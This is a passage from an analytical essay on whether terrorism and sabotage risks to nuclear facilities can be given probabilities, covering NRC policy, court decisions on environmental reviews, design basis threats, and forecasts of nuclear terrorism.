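Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief can accept every number in the example and reject the conclusion that the defender needs a different kind of analysis. Not knowing what the attacker can research is one more uncertainty, and she can assign it a probability. Let *q* be her probability that he can research B, and assume for the moment that the only alternative is no research at all. Defending against B alone saves 540,000 expected lives in either case. Splitting saves

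480,000 + 96,000 × *q*

which exceeds 540,000 when *q* is above 0.625. At 50 percent, she should defend against B, which saves 12,000 more expected lives than splitting. At 90 percent, she should split, which saves about 26,000 more.

So a defender who gives this research option a probability above 62.5 percent will split her budget by ordinary expected-value reasoning. The analysis in the example goes wrong when it stops at 0.3 and 0.6 and leaves out what the attacker may learn. Brown and Cox come close to saying this themselves when they write that experts' probabilities are not the problem as such, and that analysts can model the attacker's future information with decision trees or game trees.

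Adversarial risk analysis can include *q* among the defender's beliefs about the attacker. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) cites Brown and Cox among the critics of conventional risk analysis and offers adversarial risk analysis as a remedy.

The reply shows that the defender can still use probabilities in principle, but she has to estimate *q*. The threshold is 62.5 percent if the attacker's only alternative to no research is research on B, and about 23 percent if it is research on both attacks, so she also has to judge which kind of research he could do. As with a break-even probability, she needs no exact figure if her whole range lies on one side of the threshold. Minimax is most attractive when the range straddles the threshold, as a range of 40 to 80 percent would in the B-only case. It is much less attractive when she has good reason to think *q* is about 1 percent, because she would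 still have to split the budget, which would raise expected deaths by about 59,000.

### The exchange with Ezell and Collins

Barry Ezell and Andrew Collins, two of the authors whom the article criticized, replied in the same issue of the journal. In a one-page *Letter to the Editor* (Ezell and Collins, 2011), they complained that the article had repackaged limitations they and their colleagues had already acknowledged. They called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack.

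Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. In formal terms, if the attacker's information is finer than the defender's, the probabilities of his actions can be "mathematically unmeasurable" given hers. In the A/B example, once the attacker has researched B, his probability of using it is either 1 or 0. The defender cannot tell which from what she knows, so the probability is not a function of her information, and in that sense she cannot measure it.

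That is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. The defender can still average over the two possibilities: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The authors did this to arrive at the 576,000 lives. A die under a cup is unmeasurable in the same sense, yet everyone gives a six a probability of one in six. The difficulty comes when the defender doesn't know which possibilities to average over. The defender with the pooled attack records did not know there were two kinds of attacker, and asking her analysts to consider what terrorists know would not have revealed this. On that point Brown and Cox have the stronger argument. Their more modest claim, that experts cannot always produce useful probabilities when they lack information, is also easier to defend than the formal one.

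Ezell and Collins also objected that "simple toy examples" do not show that the proposed methods would work on real terrorism problems. The reply was that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That reasoning is sound against the claim that conditioning works the same way for terrorists as for machines, but a counterexample doesn't show how often real assessments go wrong or by how much. It also can't establish the authors' assertion that "better risk analysis is easy". Toy examples are weak evidence for their claim that techniques such as robust optimisation, simulation and hedging could do far more than expert judgements for a fraction of the cost.

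The two sides also disagreed about how well anyone forecasts conflict. Brown and Cox had cited Philip Tetlock's research on political experts to argue that expert judgements of this kind tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell and Collins called this unproven and "aloof", and pointed to a Pentagon-funded crisis warning system that had to meet standards of 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision. Brown and Cox replied by quoting an evaluation of that system, which found that a naive model could come close to these standards largely by predicting that each country would stay as it was.

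Suppose 20 of 100 countries are in conflict, and over the next year two of those conflicts end and two begin elsewhere. A forecast of no change is right about 96 countries, and 18 of the 20 conflicts it predicts occur, a precision of 90 percent. But it misses all four changes, which a warning system is meant to predict. This is a good reason to distrust the standards that Ezell and Collins cited. However, the problem concerns statistical models, so it is not evidence that intelligence analysts do worse than chance.

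## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to quantify sabotage

The Commission declined to put a probability on deliberate attacks long before Brown and Cox argued that such figures mislead. Its simpler reason was that it did not think anyone knew how to calculate one. It has held this position since the 1980s, mostly in disputes where opponents of a licence asked it to study sabotage or terrorism at a particular site. But in the same documents where it takes this position, it usually adds that the risk is low, which is hard to know if nobody can calculate the risk.

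### The exclusion in the safety goals

The 1986 safety goals, which set numerical objectives for accident risk, leave out sabotage because, the Commission said, there is "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk" from it. The Commission had said the same in its 1983 trial version, where it also committed to keeping such risks at their "present, very low, level". The Third Circuit quoted that commitment in its *Limerick Ecology Action* decision (1989). A later staff paper still listed sabotage among the subjects the goals do not address.

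Without a way to measure sabotage risk, the Commission had difficulty comparing protections against it. An older contractor study for the Commission compared anti-sabotage options by their effect on the frequency of core melt. It did not use results from assessments against the design basis threat, the official description of the attacker a plant must defeat, because those results contained no frequencies. Instead, it assumed that the options would make the events that start accidents rarer and help a plant recover from them. This method might give no value to a measure that only stopped intruders, while favoring a better backup pump.

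### The Limerick decision

A citizens' group, Limerick Ecology Action, challenged the licence of the Limerick nuclear station, 25 miles from Philadelphia, under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. The Act requires federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of their major decisions, but it does not require any particular decision. The plant's owner had produced a probabilistic risk assessment that covered fires and earthquakes as well as equipment failures. The Commission's staff wrote in their environmental statement that an analysis of sabotage was "beyond the state of the art". They still judged that the additional risk from sabotage lay within the uncertainties of the accident estimates.

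The staff's judgement that sabotage fell within the uncertainties implies a limit on the probability of an attack. Suppose the estimated frequency of core damage from accidents is 1 in 100,000 a year and the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The total stays within that range only if sabotage adds less than about 9 in 100,000 a year. If one attempt in ten would succeed, the probability of an attack must be below 9 in 10,000 a year for each reactor, or about one attempt every 11 years across 100 reactors. The staff gave no such figures, but without some belief of this kind they had no grounds for their judgement.

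The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the group on sabotage. It held that the Commission had not acted arbitrarily, because courts defer most to an agency on scientific questions and the group had not proposed a method for a meaningful analysis. The court did not find that the risk is impossible to measure. The judges said they shared the dissent's concern about leaving sabotage out, but they would not send the case back for a "standardless proceeding".

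The group did have some data. Steven Sholly of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which supported the challenge, counted at least 11 acts of insider sabotage between 1971 and 1981. If American reactors operated for a combined 500 years in that period, the rate would be 0.022 acts per reactor per year. This rate covers insider acts of every kind, so an analyst would still need to know what fraction of them could have damaged a core. The Commission's licensing boards found the evidence too weak to justify a hearing.

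The court contrasted Limerick with an earlier dispute about Three Mile Island, in which a licensing board had required the Commission's staff to consider psychological stress among the plant's neighbours, although the staff said they could not quantify it. The challengers had convincing evidence, and the staff conceded that responsible organisations were already quantifying stress. No one had made a similar concession about sabotage. Today a challenger could cite the 2006 bioterrorism assessment and insurers' models of attack frequency, and the Commission could answer with the Academies committee's criticisms. The decision therefore rests on what the parties could show at the time, and a sound method of estimating attack probabilities would undermine it.

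In the same opinion, the court ruled against the Commission on severe accidents. The Commission had argued that the risk was too remote to require a study of design changes. The court declined to assume this, noting that the Commission had spent $50 million studying severe accidents and that the owner had spent tens of millions of dollars guarding against them. Opponents later applied the same reasoning to terrorism.

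### The 1996 licence-renewal statement

The Commission's 1996 *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* examines the effects of running existing reactors for another 20 years. It says the threat of sabotage cannot be accurately quantified but concludes that the risk is small. It bases this conclusion on the Commission's security rules and on the expectation that a successful attack would release no more radioactive material than a severe accident.

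The comparison with accidents doesn't establish that the risk of sabotage is small. In the first section's hypothetical reactor, accidents damage the core once in 100,000 years. If saboteurs caused the same damage once in 1,000 years, they would kill a hundred times as many people on average as accidents do. Accident risk is small because severe accidents are rare. To conclude that sabotage risk is also small, the Commission had to believe that successful sabotage is rare, and its only evidence for that was the security rules.

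### The grounds of the Private Fuel Storage decision

The company Private Fuel Storage wanted to store spent reactor fuel in casks on the Skull Valley Goshute reservation in Utah. After the September 2001 attacks, Utah asked for a hearing on the effects of a suicide attack with a loaded airliner. A licensing board refused that December. A week earlier, another board had agreed to hear a terrorism claim against a planned fuel factory at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

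In *Brief of Duke Cogema Stone & Webster* (2002), the factory's lawyers, Silverman, Polonsky and Mashhadi, asked the Commission to overrule the second board. They argued that an attack must be foreseeable at the particular facility, not just somewhere in the country. They also cited a 1978 ruling in which an Oregon court called terrorism at a nuclear plant "too remote and speculative" to justify an injunction.

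The Commission decided these two cases and two others on 18 December 2002. In its main opinion, *Private Fuel Storage L.L.C.* (2002), it held that the environmental statute does not require a review of terrorism. It gave several reasons and considered each sufficient on its own.

The Commission first argued that the link between licensing the storage site and a third party crashing an aircraft into it was too weak, particularly because the terrorist threat was "entirely independent of the facility". But an attack on the site requires the site to exist, even if terrorism in general does not depend on it, and models of attacker choice treat each new target as an option that may change the attacker's plans. A better argument would have been that the fuel had to be kept somewhere, so the licence might have moved a risk instead of creating one.

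The Commission's second reason was that it could not determine the likelihood of an attack on a particular facility. It said that even a qualitative assessment would be highly speculative, and that no state-of-the-art method could produce a reliable figure. It contrasted terrorism with earthquakes and storms, which analysts can predict reasonably well from geological and weather records. Utah had not offered a method for estimating the likelihood, and had instead asked the Commission to assume an attack and study the consequences. The Commission replied that this would turn the review into guesswork and distort the comparison of costs and benefits.

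Third, the Commission called Utah's proposal a "worst case" analysis, and the Supreme Court had held in 1989 that the statute does not require one. Anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune, so such studies have no natural end. The Commission also worried that every federal decision on a bridge, dam or highway might then need a study of terrorism. That objection is persuasive against a duty to imagine every possible attack. It is weaker against a request to study one specified attack, and the Commission itself specifies an attacker whenever it writes a design basis threat.

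The fourth ground was the need for secrecy. Environmental reviews invite public comment, and opponents can contest the findings at hearings, where a useful discussion of sabotage would reveal weaknesses and defences. The Supreme Court had said in 1981 that the Navy should carry out an environmental review even if it could not publish the results. The Commission argued that a secret review would add nothing to the studies it already had under way, and that circulating more sensitive documents would increase the risk of leaks.

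The Commission also argued that the analysis would duplicate its existing work. Since the attacks, it had sent reactor operators more than 30 updates to its threat advisories, ordered extra security at all 104 licensed power reactors, and begun research on aircraft crashes. It claimed to be reviewing terrorism "from nearly every conceivable angle". This is a reasonable argument against doing the work twice, but it undermines the claim that no useful analysis was possible, since the Commission was already studying vulnerabilities and consequences without an attack probability.

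### Unquantifiable but minuscule

The Commission said that it could not calculate the probability of an attack, but then guessed that the probability of Utah's scenario was "actually minuscule". It cited better airport screening, stronger cockpit doors and more intelligence work. It added that terrorists would find other targets more inviting than casks in a remote desert, and that the casks' strength made a large release unlikely.

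The two statements are not strictly contradictory. The Commission said it could not quantify the chance of an attack on a given facility, while its guess was about the chance that an airliner would both hit the site and cause a catastrophe. If a hit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance of an attack were no more than 1 in 100 a year, the combined probability would be at most 1 in 100,000 a year. An analyst can therefore put a low upper bound on the risk without a precise attack probability, provided the consequences are well understood.

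The Commission had not yet established that they were. In the same opinion, it acknowledged that final results from its research on aircraft crashes were not available. It also concluded that it could not determine the risk of terrorism at "other nuclear facilities", many of which, unlike this site, are not in remote deserts. Its argument that the risk at this site was low was plausible, but it did not support the argument with numbers, and the argument does not apply to every reactor.

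The legal phrase "remote and speculative" obscures the same problem. A danger is remote if it is unlikely and speculative if there is little evidence about it. A lack of evidence therefore makes a danger speculative but doesn't show that it is remote. The Commission cited an earlier case on the transport of nuclear materials, in which an appeals court observed that even the most worried commentators could say only that sabotage added an "unascertainable risk". Such a risk could be one in a billion or one in a thousand.

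The Commission has an uncertainty set, in the previous section's terms, and can call the risk small only if the upper end of that set is low. If annual attack probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 were all defensible, and one attempt in ten would damage a core, the frequency of core damage from attacks would be between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 a year. The Commission's benchmark for accidents, 1 in 10,000 a year, falls inside that range, so the Commission could not tell whether the risk was small by its own standard.

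The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* cites the 9/11 Commission's finding that al-Qaeda operatives had considered a nuclear plant near New York as a target. They rejected it partly because they thought the airspace around it would be protected. One abandoned idea isn't enough to estimate a frequency, but it makes the upper end harder to dismiss, because it shows that capable attackers have considered such targets and that their beliefs about the defences affected their choice.

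### The Ninth Circuit and the Third Circuit disagree

The Commission used the same grounds to refuse a terrorism review for a spent-fuel store at Diablo Canyon, a plant in California. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all of those grounds in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace* (2006). The court thought the Commission's own efforts against terrorism were inconsistent with calling an attack remote and speculative. The Third Circuit had reasoned similarly about severe accidents in 1989.

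The Ninth Circuit also held that an agency does not need a numerical probability to study how attackers might strike and what the environmental effects would be. It did not consider such a study worst-case analysis. It held that secrecy could limit what the agency published but did not excuse it from doing the study. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2007.

The Commission's staff then carried out the analysis that the agency had said would be meaningless. They screened possible attacks for plausibility, estimated the radiation doses that the remaining scenarios could cause, and concluded that the store would have no significant environmental impact. They did not assign annual frequencies to the scenarios. The Ninth Circuit upheld the result in 2011, so a conditional analysis can satisfy a court. But screening attacks for plausibility still relies on an unquantified judgement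 about their likelihood.

In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (2009), the Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion. The state wanted a terrorism review before the Commission renewed the Oyster Creek plant's licence. The court held that an attack was too far removed from the renewal, because it would require both a criminal act by a third party and a failure by the government agencies responsible for preventing it. The court added that the 1996 statement had already considered sabotage and that New Jersey had not shown why Oyster Creek was different.

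The Third Circuit's reasoning on causation is open to challenge because the Commission regulates plant security and so has some control over whether an attack succeeds. The court's second, more practical reason is that officials may learn little from another document if an attack would release no more radioactive material than accidents the Commission has already studied. That reason applies only to consequences, since a study of accidents doesn't show how often people attack or which defences would stop them.

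The Commission has followed the Ninth Circuit's ruling only for facilities within that circuit, which includes California, Arizona and Washington. As a result, two storage sites with the same casks can receive different environmental reviews if one is in California and the other in New Jersey. The courts disagree about what federal agencies must study, but neither required the Commission to calculate an attack probability.

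### A specified attacker instead of a probability

Plant security comes under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, under which the Commission assumes an attack will happen rather than estimating its likelihood. The design basis threat describes the attackers' general capabilities, but the Commission keeps the details secret. According to a Commission staff paper, power reactors must defend against radiological sabotage, while fuel facilities with the most sensitive nuclear material must defend against theft or diversion.

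A licensee must provide "high assurance" that its guards, barriers and procedures can protect the plant against this attacker. The phrase has no numerical value. In 2016 the Commission told its staff that "high assurance" meant the same as "reasonable assurance", the general standard in its safety rules.

The Commission tests the result with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to defeat the plant's guards. A 2005 law requires it to evaluate security at each plant at least once every three years. An exercise can reveal a poor plan or slow response that an inspector would miss on paper, but a few exercises can't establish a high success rate. If a plant's guards would lose to the specified attackers one time in five, they would still pass a single exercise 80 percent of the time and two independent exercises 64 percent of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of one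 in 20 at the usual 95 percent confidence level would take 59 successes in a row, or 177 years at one exercise every three years.

Real exercises also vary, and inspectors learn from how a team performs as well as from who wins. Their findings can support a judgement that a plant is well defended against the specified attacker, but they provide no evidence about how often such an attacker will appear.

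Some newer rules are based on what would happen if the defences failed. Since 2009 the Commission has required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large commercial aircraft hitting the plant, without estimating how likely that is. They must identify features that, with less reliance on operators, would protect the spent fuel and keep either the core cooled or the containment intact. A 2024 proposal for advanced reactors would have eased security requirements for plants shown to keep doses beyond the site boundary below set values after an attack. For a reactor that contains little radioactive material, this can be a stronger argument than any claim about attackers, because their decisions cannot change the physical limit on the release.

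### The judgement inside the design basis threat

Critics object that the Commission still judges likelihood when it decides which attackers a plant must be able to defend against. A larger, better-equipped group is always possible, so the Commission has to set a limit. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the Commission increased the required number of attackers after September 11, 2001. The attacks that day had changed officials' view of which threats were credible, and therefore of how likely those threats were.

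The Commission's limit on the size of the attacking group that plants must defend against also implies a bound on the likelihood of an attack by a larger group, just as a security budget does. If officials exclude a larger group because protecting against it is not worth the cost, they are acting as if the probability of such an attack is below the break-even probability, where the expected benefit of protection equals its cost.

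Under a longstanding rule, reactor licensees don't have to design their plants against attacks by "enemies of the United States", because national defence is the government's job. The Commission also defines the threat partly by what a private guard force can reasonably defend against. So its refusal to require defences against aircraft at spent-fuel stores, which it mentioned in the Utah case, doesn't necessarily mean that it thinks an air attack improbable. It may have refused because it considers the government better placed to stop one.

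But a reader who sees only the final threat can't tell how much each reason influenced it. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found the process generally logical, but it also found that staff had reduced parts of the proposed threat after hearing from the industry, which created the appearance that the changes reflected what companies thought feasible to defend against. It recommended explicit criteria for the commissioners' decisions. The unexplained reasoning is a more serious problem than the continued use of likelihood. Choosing a threat requires only a rough judgement about which attackers are credible, which is much easier to defend than an annual probability. But when officials combine that judgement with cost and legal responsibility and publish none of the reasoning, outsiders can't check whether the threat is too weak.

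A fixed threat can also lead a plant to do only what the test requires. If every plant prepares for exactly the specified group, an attacker who guesses the group's size has a reason to bring more people. Keeping the details secret makes the size harder to guess, but not impossible.

### A similar conclusion about weapons sites

Another National Research Council committee studied security at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, which also rely on a design basis threat and spend heavily on guards. It examined whether the kind of risk assessment used for reactors could help the sites balance security against cost and operations. Its 2011 report, *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex*, advised against trying to solve that problem with more quantitative or more precise estimates of security risk.

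The committee's main reason was that there is no comprehensive analytical basis for listing the strategies a creative adversary might use or for assigning them probabilities. This objection is broader than the Commission's, because even with a reliable estimate of how often attacks occur, an analyst would still have to divide that frequency among methods that include some nobody has thought of.

Although the report rejected a particular kind of number, it favoured structured ways of thinking about security risk, which it expected to help officials understand vulnerabilities and use resources better. The report provides some independent evidence, because the Commission did not write it and the Energy Department had an incentive to find a cheaper method. However, only an abbreviated version is public, so outsiders cannot examine the full evidence. Weapons sites are also an extreme case, because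 losing a single weapon could be catastrophic and officials may want strong protection even if an attack is very unlikely.

### Security rules in 2025 and 2026

The Commission is now rewriting much of this system under the presidential order of May 2025. In February 2026 it dropped three planned rules, one dating from 2007, on the security of spent fuel and a geological repository. It cited its new priorities among the reasons, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026).

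In April the commissioners voted to change the exercises. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the Commission, which has conducted these inspections since 1991, will stop leading the exercises by 2028 and will instead observe while licensees lead them. Its staff had recommended a revised programme with two exercises, but under the approved plan they will observe one licensee-conducted exercise after 2028. The Commission says its new security inspections will need about half the previous resources and will concentrate on the issues that matter most. Its fact sheet (2026) adds that it will keep the authority to review and approve exercise scenarios.

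For the weak plant in the earlier example, cutting the exercises from two to one would lower the chance of exposing the weakness from 36 to 20 percent. Better-designed exercises could offset some of that loss. A company that runs the test deciding whether it must spend more on guards also has a conflict of interest, which is harder to offset, so the Commission's control over the scenario is important.

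In June the Commission proposed wider changes. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would replace many prescriptive rules, which tell a plant what measures to take, with performance-based ones, which state the result it must achieve. Spent-fuel stores outside a reactor's protected area could adopt security programmes suited to their "risk profile". If the Commission still cannot estimate attack probabilities, it will have to distinguish those profiles mainly by consequences and vulnerability, or by unstated judgements about which sites attackers prefer.

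The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposal would let owners "dramatically weaken" protection to save money. A performance-based rule is not necessarily weaker, since a plant can sometimes achieve the same result more cheaply. But such a rule depends on a reliable test of the result, and the Commission is proposing it while reducing its own role in the exercises. The two changes are more concerning together than either would be alone.

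On 1 May, the Commission proposed a separate licensing framework for microreactors and other low-consequence designs, as the law firm Pillsbury describes. On 1 July, the Commission (2026) proposed making its reactor licensing rules more risk-informed and performance-based. Power Magazine reports that formal safety findings would still depend on "reasonable assurance". Greater use of accident probabilities would not in itself produce an estimate of the probability of sabotage. A plant could have excellent estimates of how often its pumps fail and still base its security on a specified attacker.

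### Seven County and environmental reviews

The environmental rules are also changing, which could affect the disagreement between the courts. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court considered a proposed crude oil railway in Utah. According to Power Magazine's summary of the ruling, an agency need not analyse the effects of projects that are outside its control or separate in time or place from the one under review. The Court also told judges to give agencies substantial deference on the scope of their reviews.

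In July 2026 the Commission relied on that decision when it proposed to narrow its reviews. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *NRC Proposed Rule Narrowing NEPA Requirements* (2026) quotes a definition of "effects" that would focus on radiological effects within the Commission's statutory authority to regulate. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) traces the definition to *Seven County* and to *Public Citizen*, a 2004 Supreme Court decision on effects that an agency has no power to prevent. The California Attorney General has asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the Commission must meet its statutory duties to protect the environment and the public.

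The new definition would not clearly exclude terrorism, because a release of radioactive material after an attack is a radiological effect and the Commission has authority over plant security. The Supreme Court's reasoning helps the Commission more, because an attacker's decision is outside the Commission's control. The Third Circuit had already used a similar argument about causation in 2009. The deference required by *Seven County* also makes it harder for a court to reject an agency's judgement that a terrorism study would not help it decide.

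The Ninth Circuit could still distinguish the cases. The railway dispute concerned oil wells and refineries that others would build and operate, whereas at Diablo Canyon any release would come from the licensed facility itself. *Seven County* did not expressly overrule the 2006 decision, which still binds the Commission in the western states unless the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court rules otherwise. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear Streamlined NEPA Proposed Rules Add Complexity* (2026) reports that another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, appeared on 21 July to endorse several of the principles behind the Commission's proposal.

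A rule that took effect on 29 April 2026 expanded the categories of action that the Commission exempts from detailed environmental review, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*. As a result, some licensing decisions no longer reach the question of whether to quantify sabotage. The Commission is scheduled to publish the larger proposals, the final security and environmental rules, on 23 November 2026.

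## Whether attack forecasts can be checked

The Commission, the Academies committee and the defenders of expert probabilities disagree partly about facts: whether attackers change their plans when defences improve, whether experts who estimate the same attack probability agree with each other, and whether their forecasts come true. There is useful evidence on these questions for attacks that happen many times a year, but very little for the rare catastrophes that worry regulators most.

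### Metal detectors and displacement

In January 1973 American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors. There were eleven hijackings of American aircraft over the next four years. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that there would have been 41 to 67 more without the screening and the higher chance of capture that came with it.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for the attacks that had replaced those hijackings. They expected terrorist groups to behave like businesses, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, and to switch to similar attacks when one type became more costly. Their data were quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988. In its simplest form, the kind of model they used is:

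*y*(*t*) = *c* + *A* · *y*(*t* − 1) + *b* · *z*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

Here *y*(*t*) lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter *t*, and *c* is a constant for each type. The matrix *A* describes how last quarter's attacks of every type affect this quarter's, *z*(*t*) is 0 before the new defence and 1 afterwards, *b* is the defence's immediate effect, and *e*(*t*) is chance variation. Suppose screening immediately cuts hijackings by six a quarter, and half of any change in hijackings carries over to the next quarter. Hijackings eventually fall by 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …, or 12 a quarter. If each prevented hijacking also leads to 0.2 more kidnappings a quarter later, kidnappings eventually rise by 2.4 a quarter, which offsets a fifth of the fall in hijackings.

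In the real data, metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages increased. Whether this displacement was partial or complete depends on what one counts. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) interpret the study as showing almost no net benefit, because the replacement attacks killed as many civilians. In an account published by the NSF, the US science funding agency, Sandler said that when attackers switched from facilities to people, there may have been fewer incidents but more harm to people.

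Those two findings are compatible. If a measure prevents ten hijackings that would have killed one person each, and the attackers instead carry out four assassinations and kidnappings that kill ten people in all, displacement is 40 percent by incidents and 100 percent by deaths. An analyst who counted only hijackings would call the measure a success. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site rates airport screening "Promising" specifically for reducing hijackings.

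The evidence for displacement is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. The United States and Cuba signed an agreement on hijackers in February 1973, in the same quarter that screening began, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in quarterly data. Kidnappings and assassinations may also have increased in the 1970s for reasons other than screening. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada found "almost a complete absence" of high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. It concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but said only that displacement may occur.

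Still, the study supports the Academies committee's main complaint about the 2006 bioterrorism assessment. Using a tree with fixed probabilities for the attackers' choices, analysts would have credited the detectors with every prevented hijacking and missed the extra kidnappings. The committee's worst-case models assume that attackers always find the most damaging alternative, which the results don't show. A hijacker who wants to reach another country, for example, gains nothing from an assassination. Enders and Sandler could estimate how attackers responded only because there were enough attacks to compare from before and after the detectors were introduced.

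### Surveys and models of nuclear and biological attack

There is no similar record for nuclear terrorism or mass-casualty biological attacks, so forecasters have relied on judgement. Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security specialists in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published the results without attributing individual answers. These are the estimates for the following ten years:

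| Attack | Median | Average | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion anywhere in the world | 20% | 29.2% | From 0% to 100%, with four answers of 100% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 20% | 32.6% | Three answers below 4%, four of 97% or more |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 40% | 39.8% | Nine answers of 3% or less, nine of 80% or more |

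The median of 20 percent over ten years corresponds to about 2.2 percent a year, and the median of 10 percent over five years to 2.1 percent a year, so the two medians were consistent with each other. That consistency is little evidence of accuracy, because individual answers covered almost the whole scale. Lugar said that he had asked people whose opinions he valued and that the survey was not a scientific poll.

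Later writers didn't always preserve the wording of the questions. A 2005 paper quoted by Johns Hopkins APL (2024) gives 29.2 percent as the experts' probability of a nuclear attack on the United States. The survey had asked about an attack anywhere in the world, by a government or by terrorists, so a regulator who relied on the paper would have applied a worldwide estimate to the United States alone.

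In 2006, Matthew Bunn used an event tree to estimate a 29 percent chance of nuclear terrorism over a decade. This is close to the survey's average, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure because the survey also included attacks by governments, and because Bunn's inputs were also judgements. Downes and Hobbs examined two of those inputs, a 30 percent annual chance that a group tries a particular route to obtaining material and a 20 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. Bunn based these on two groups that had tried and failed, and he acknowledged that this record was limited.

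The estimate is sensitive to such inputs. A 29 percent chance over ten years implies about 3.4 percent a year. If Bunn had thought success half as likely on every route, his ten-year estimate would have fallen to about 16 percent. He invited readers who disagreed with his numbers to substitute their own. That is a sensible use of the model, but it means that the output cannot settle a disagreement about those numbers.

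### The claimed nine orders of magnitude

According to Downes and Hobbs, published estimates of the annual probability of nuclear terrorism range from one in three billion to more than one in two, a difference of nine orders of magnitude. They take the low figure from the political scientist John Mueller and the high one from Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of nuclear security who also took part in Lugar's survey.

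The comparison is flawed because neither figure is an annual probability. Allison wrote in 2004 that an attack on America was more likely than not in the decade ahead, and a 50 percent chance over ten years is about 6.7 percent a year. Mueller's figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. He imagined a group that must overcome 20 obstacles and has a one-in-three chance at each, which gives one in 3²⁰, or about one in 3.5 billion. He would also have needed the number of attempts each year to turn this into an annual probability.

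Correcting the units doesn't remove the disagreement. Even if ten groups tried every year, Mueller's figure would imply an annual probability of about one in 350 million, more than 20 million times lower than Allison's. The disagreement comes largely from the way a long chain multiplies small differences in judgement:

| Chance of overcoming each of 20 obstacles | Chance of overcoming all 20 |
|---|---|
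| 90% | 12% |
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 33% | About 1 in 3.5 billion |

The calculation also treats the obstacles as independent. As in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, this probably makes the result too low, but nobody has data to show by how much.

Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", meaning that there is too little relevant data for any analyst to give it a meaningful probability. They would use models to find out where experts disagree and why. That is good advice, and experts could apply it to the table by discussing which obstacles should be assigned 90 percent and which 33 percent. But the conclusion goes too far if it means that all estimates are equally uninformative, because some of the highest have already failed a test.

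### What a quiet record can show

In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the coming year at about 20 percent. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2007) replied that it was about ten times lower. If the chance had stayed at 20 percent a year, the probability of no attack in the 19 years since then would be 1.4 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would be 68 percent. The absence of an attack is therefore almost 50 times more likely under the lower figure, although Garwin's estimate covered only the first of those years.

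Most forecasts are harder to test. Compare an annual probability of 1 percent with one of 0.1 percent:

- At 1 percent, 20 years pass without an attack with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent.
- At 0.1 percent, they do so with probability 0.999²⁰, or about 98 percent.

Twenty quiet years are therefore only 1.2 times as likely under the lower figure. Someone who first thought the two figures equally plausible should raise their confidence in the lower one from 50 percent to about 55 percent. A quiet record would have to last about 330 years, with the probability constant throughout, to favour the lower figure by 20 to one.

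An attack would be much more informative. The chance of at least one attack in 20 years is 18 percent at the higher rate and 2 percent at the lower, a ratio of about nine to one. This is why official opinion about terrorism can stay the same for decades and then change suddenly. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) reports that American intelligence analysts concluded in estimates from 1976, 1977 and 1986 that a few groups could build a nuclear bomb but were unlikely to because of constraints on their behaviour. The attacks of September 2001 transformed that view by showing that some groups wanted to kill on a very large scale.

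People also read too much into periods without attacks. Four years after Lugar's survey, another Arms Control Wonk (2009) post suggested that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. But the average estimate for a dirty bomb was 27 percent, which implies a 73 percent chance of five years without one. The decade without such an attack after the survey conclusively refuted only the respondents who had answered 100 percent.

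The absence of an attack also doesn't show why none has occurred. Melley (2017), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, notes that experts do not agree on why terrorists have not carried out a nuclear attack. Few groups may want to, the task may be too difficult, or security measures may have stopped them. Governments spent billions of dollars on nuclear security between 2010 and 2016, so someone who gave a high estimate in 2004 can argue that such warnings led to the measures that prevented an attack. Governments that cut this spending because no attack had occurred could remove the protection that had prevented one.

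### Tetlock's experts and random guessing

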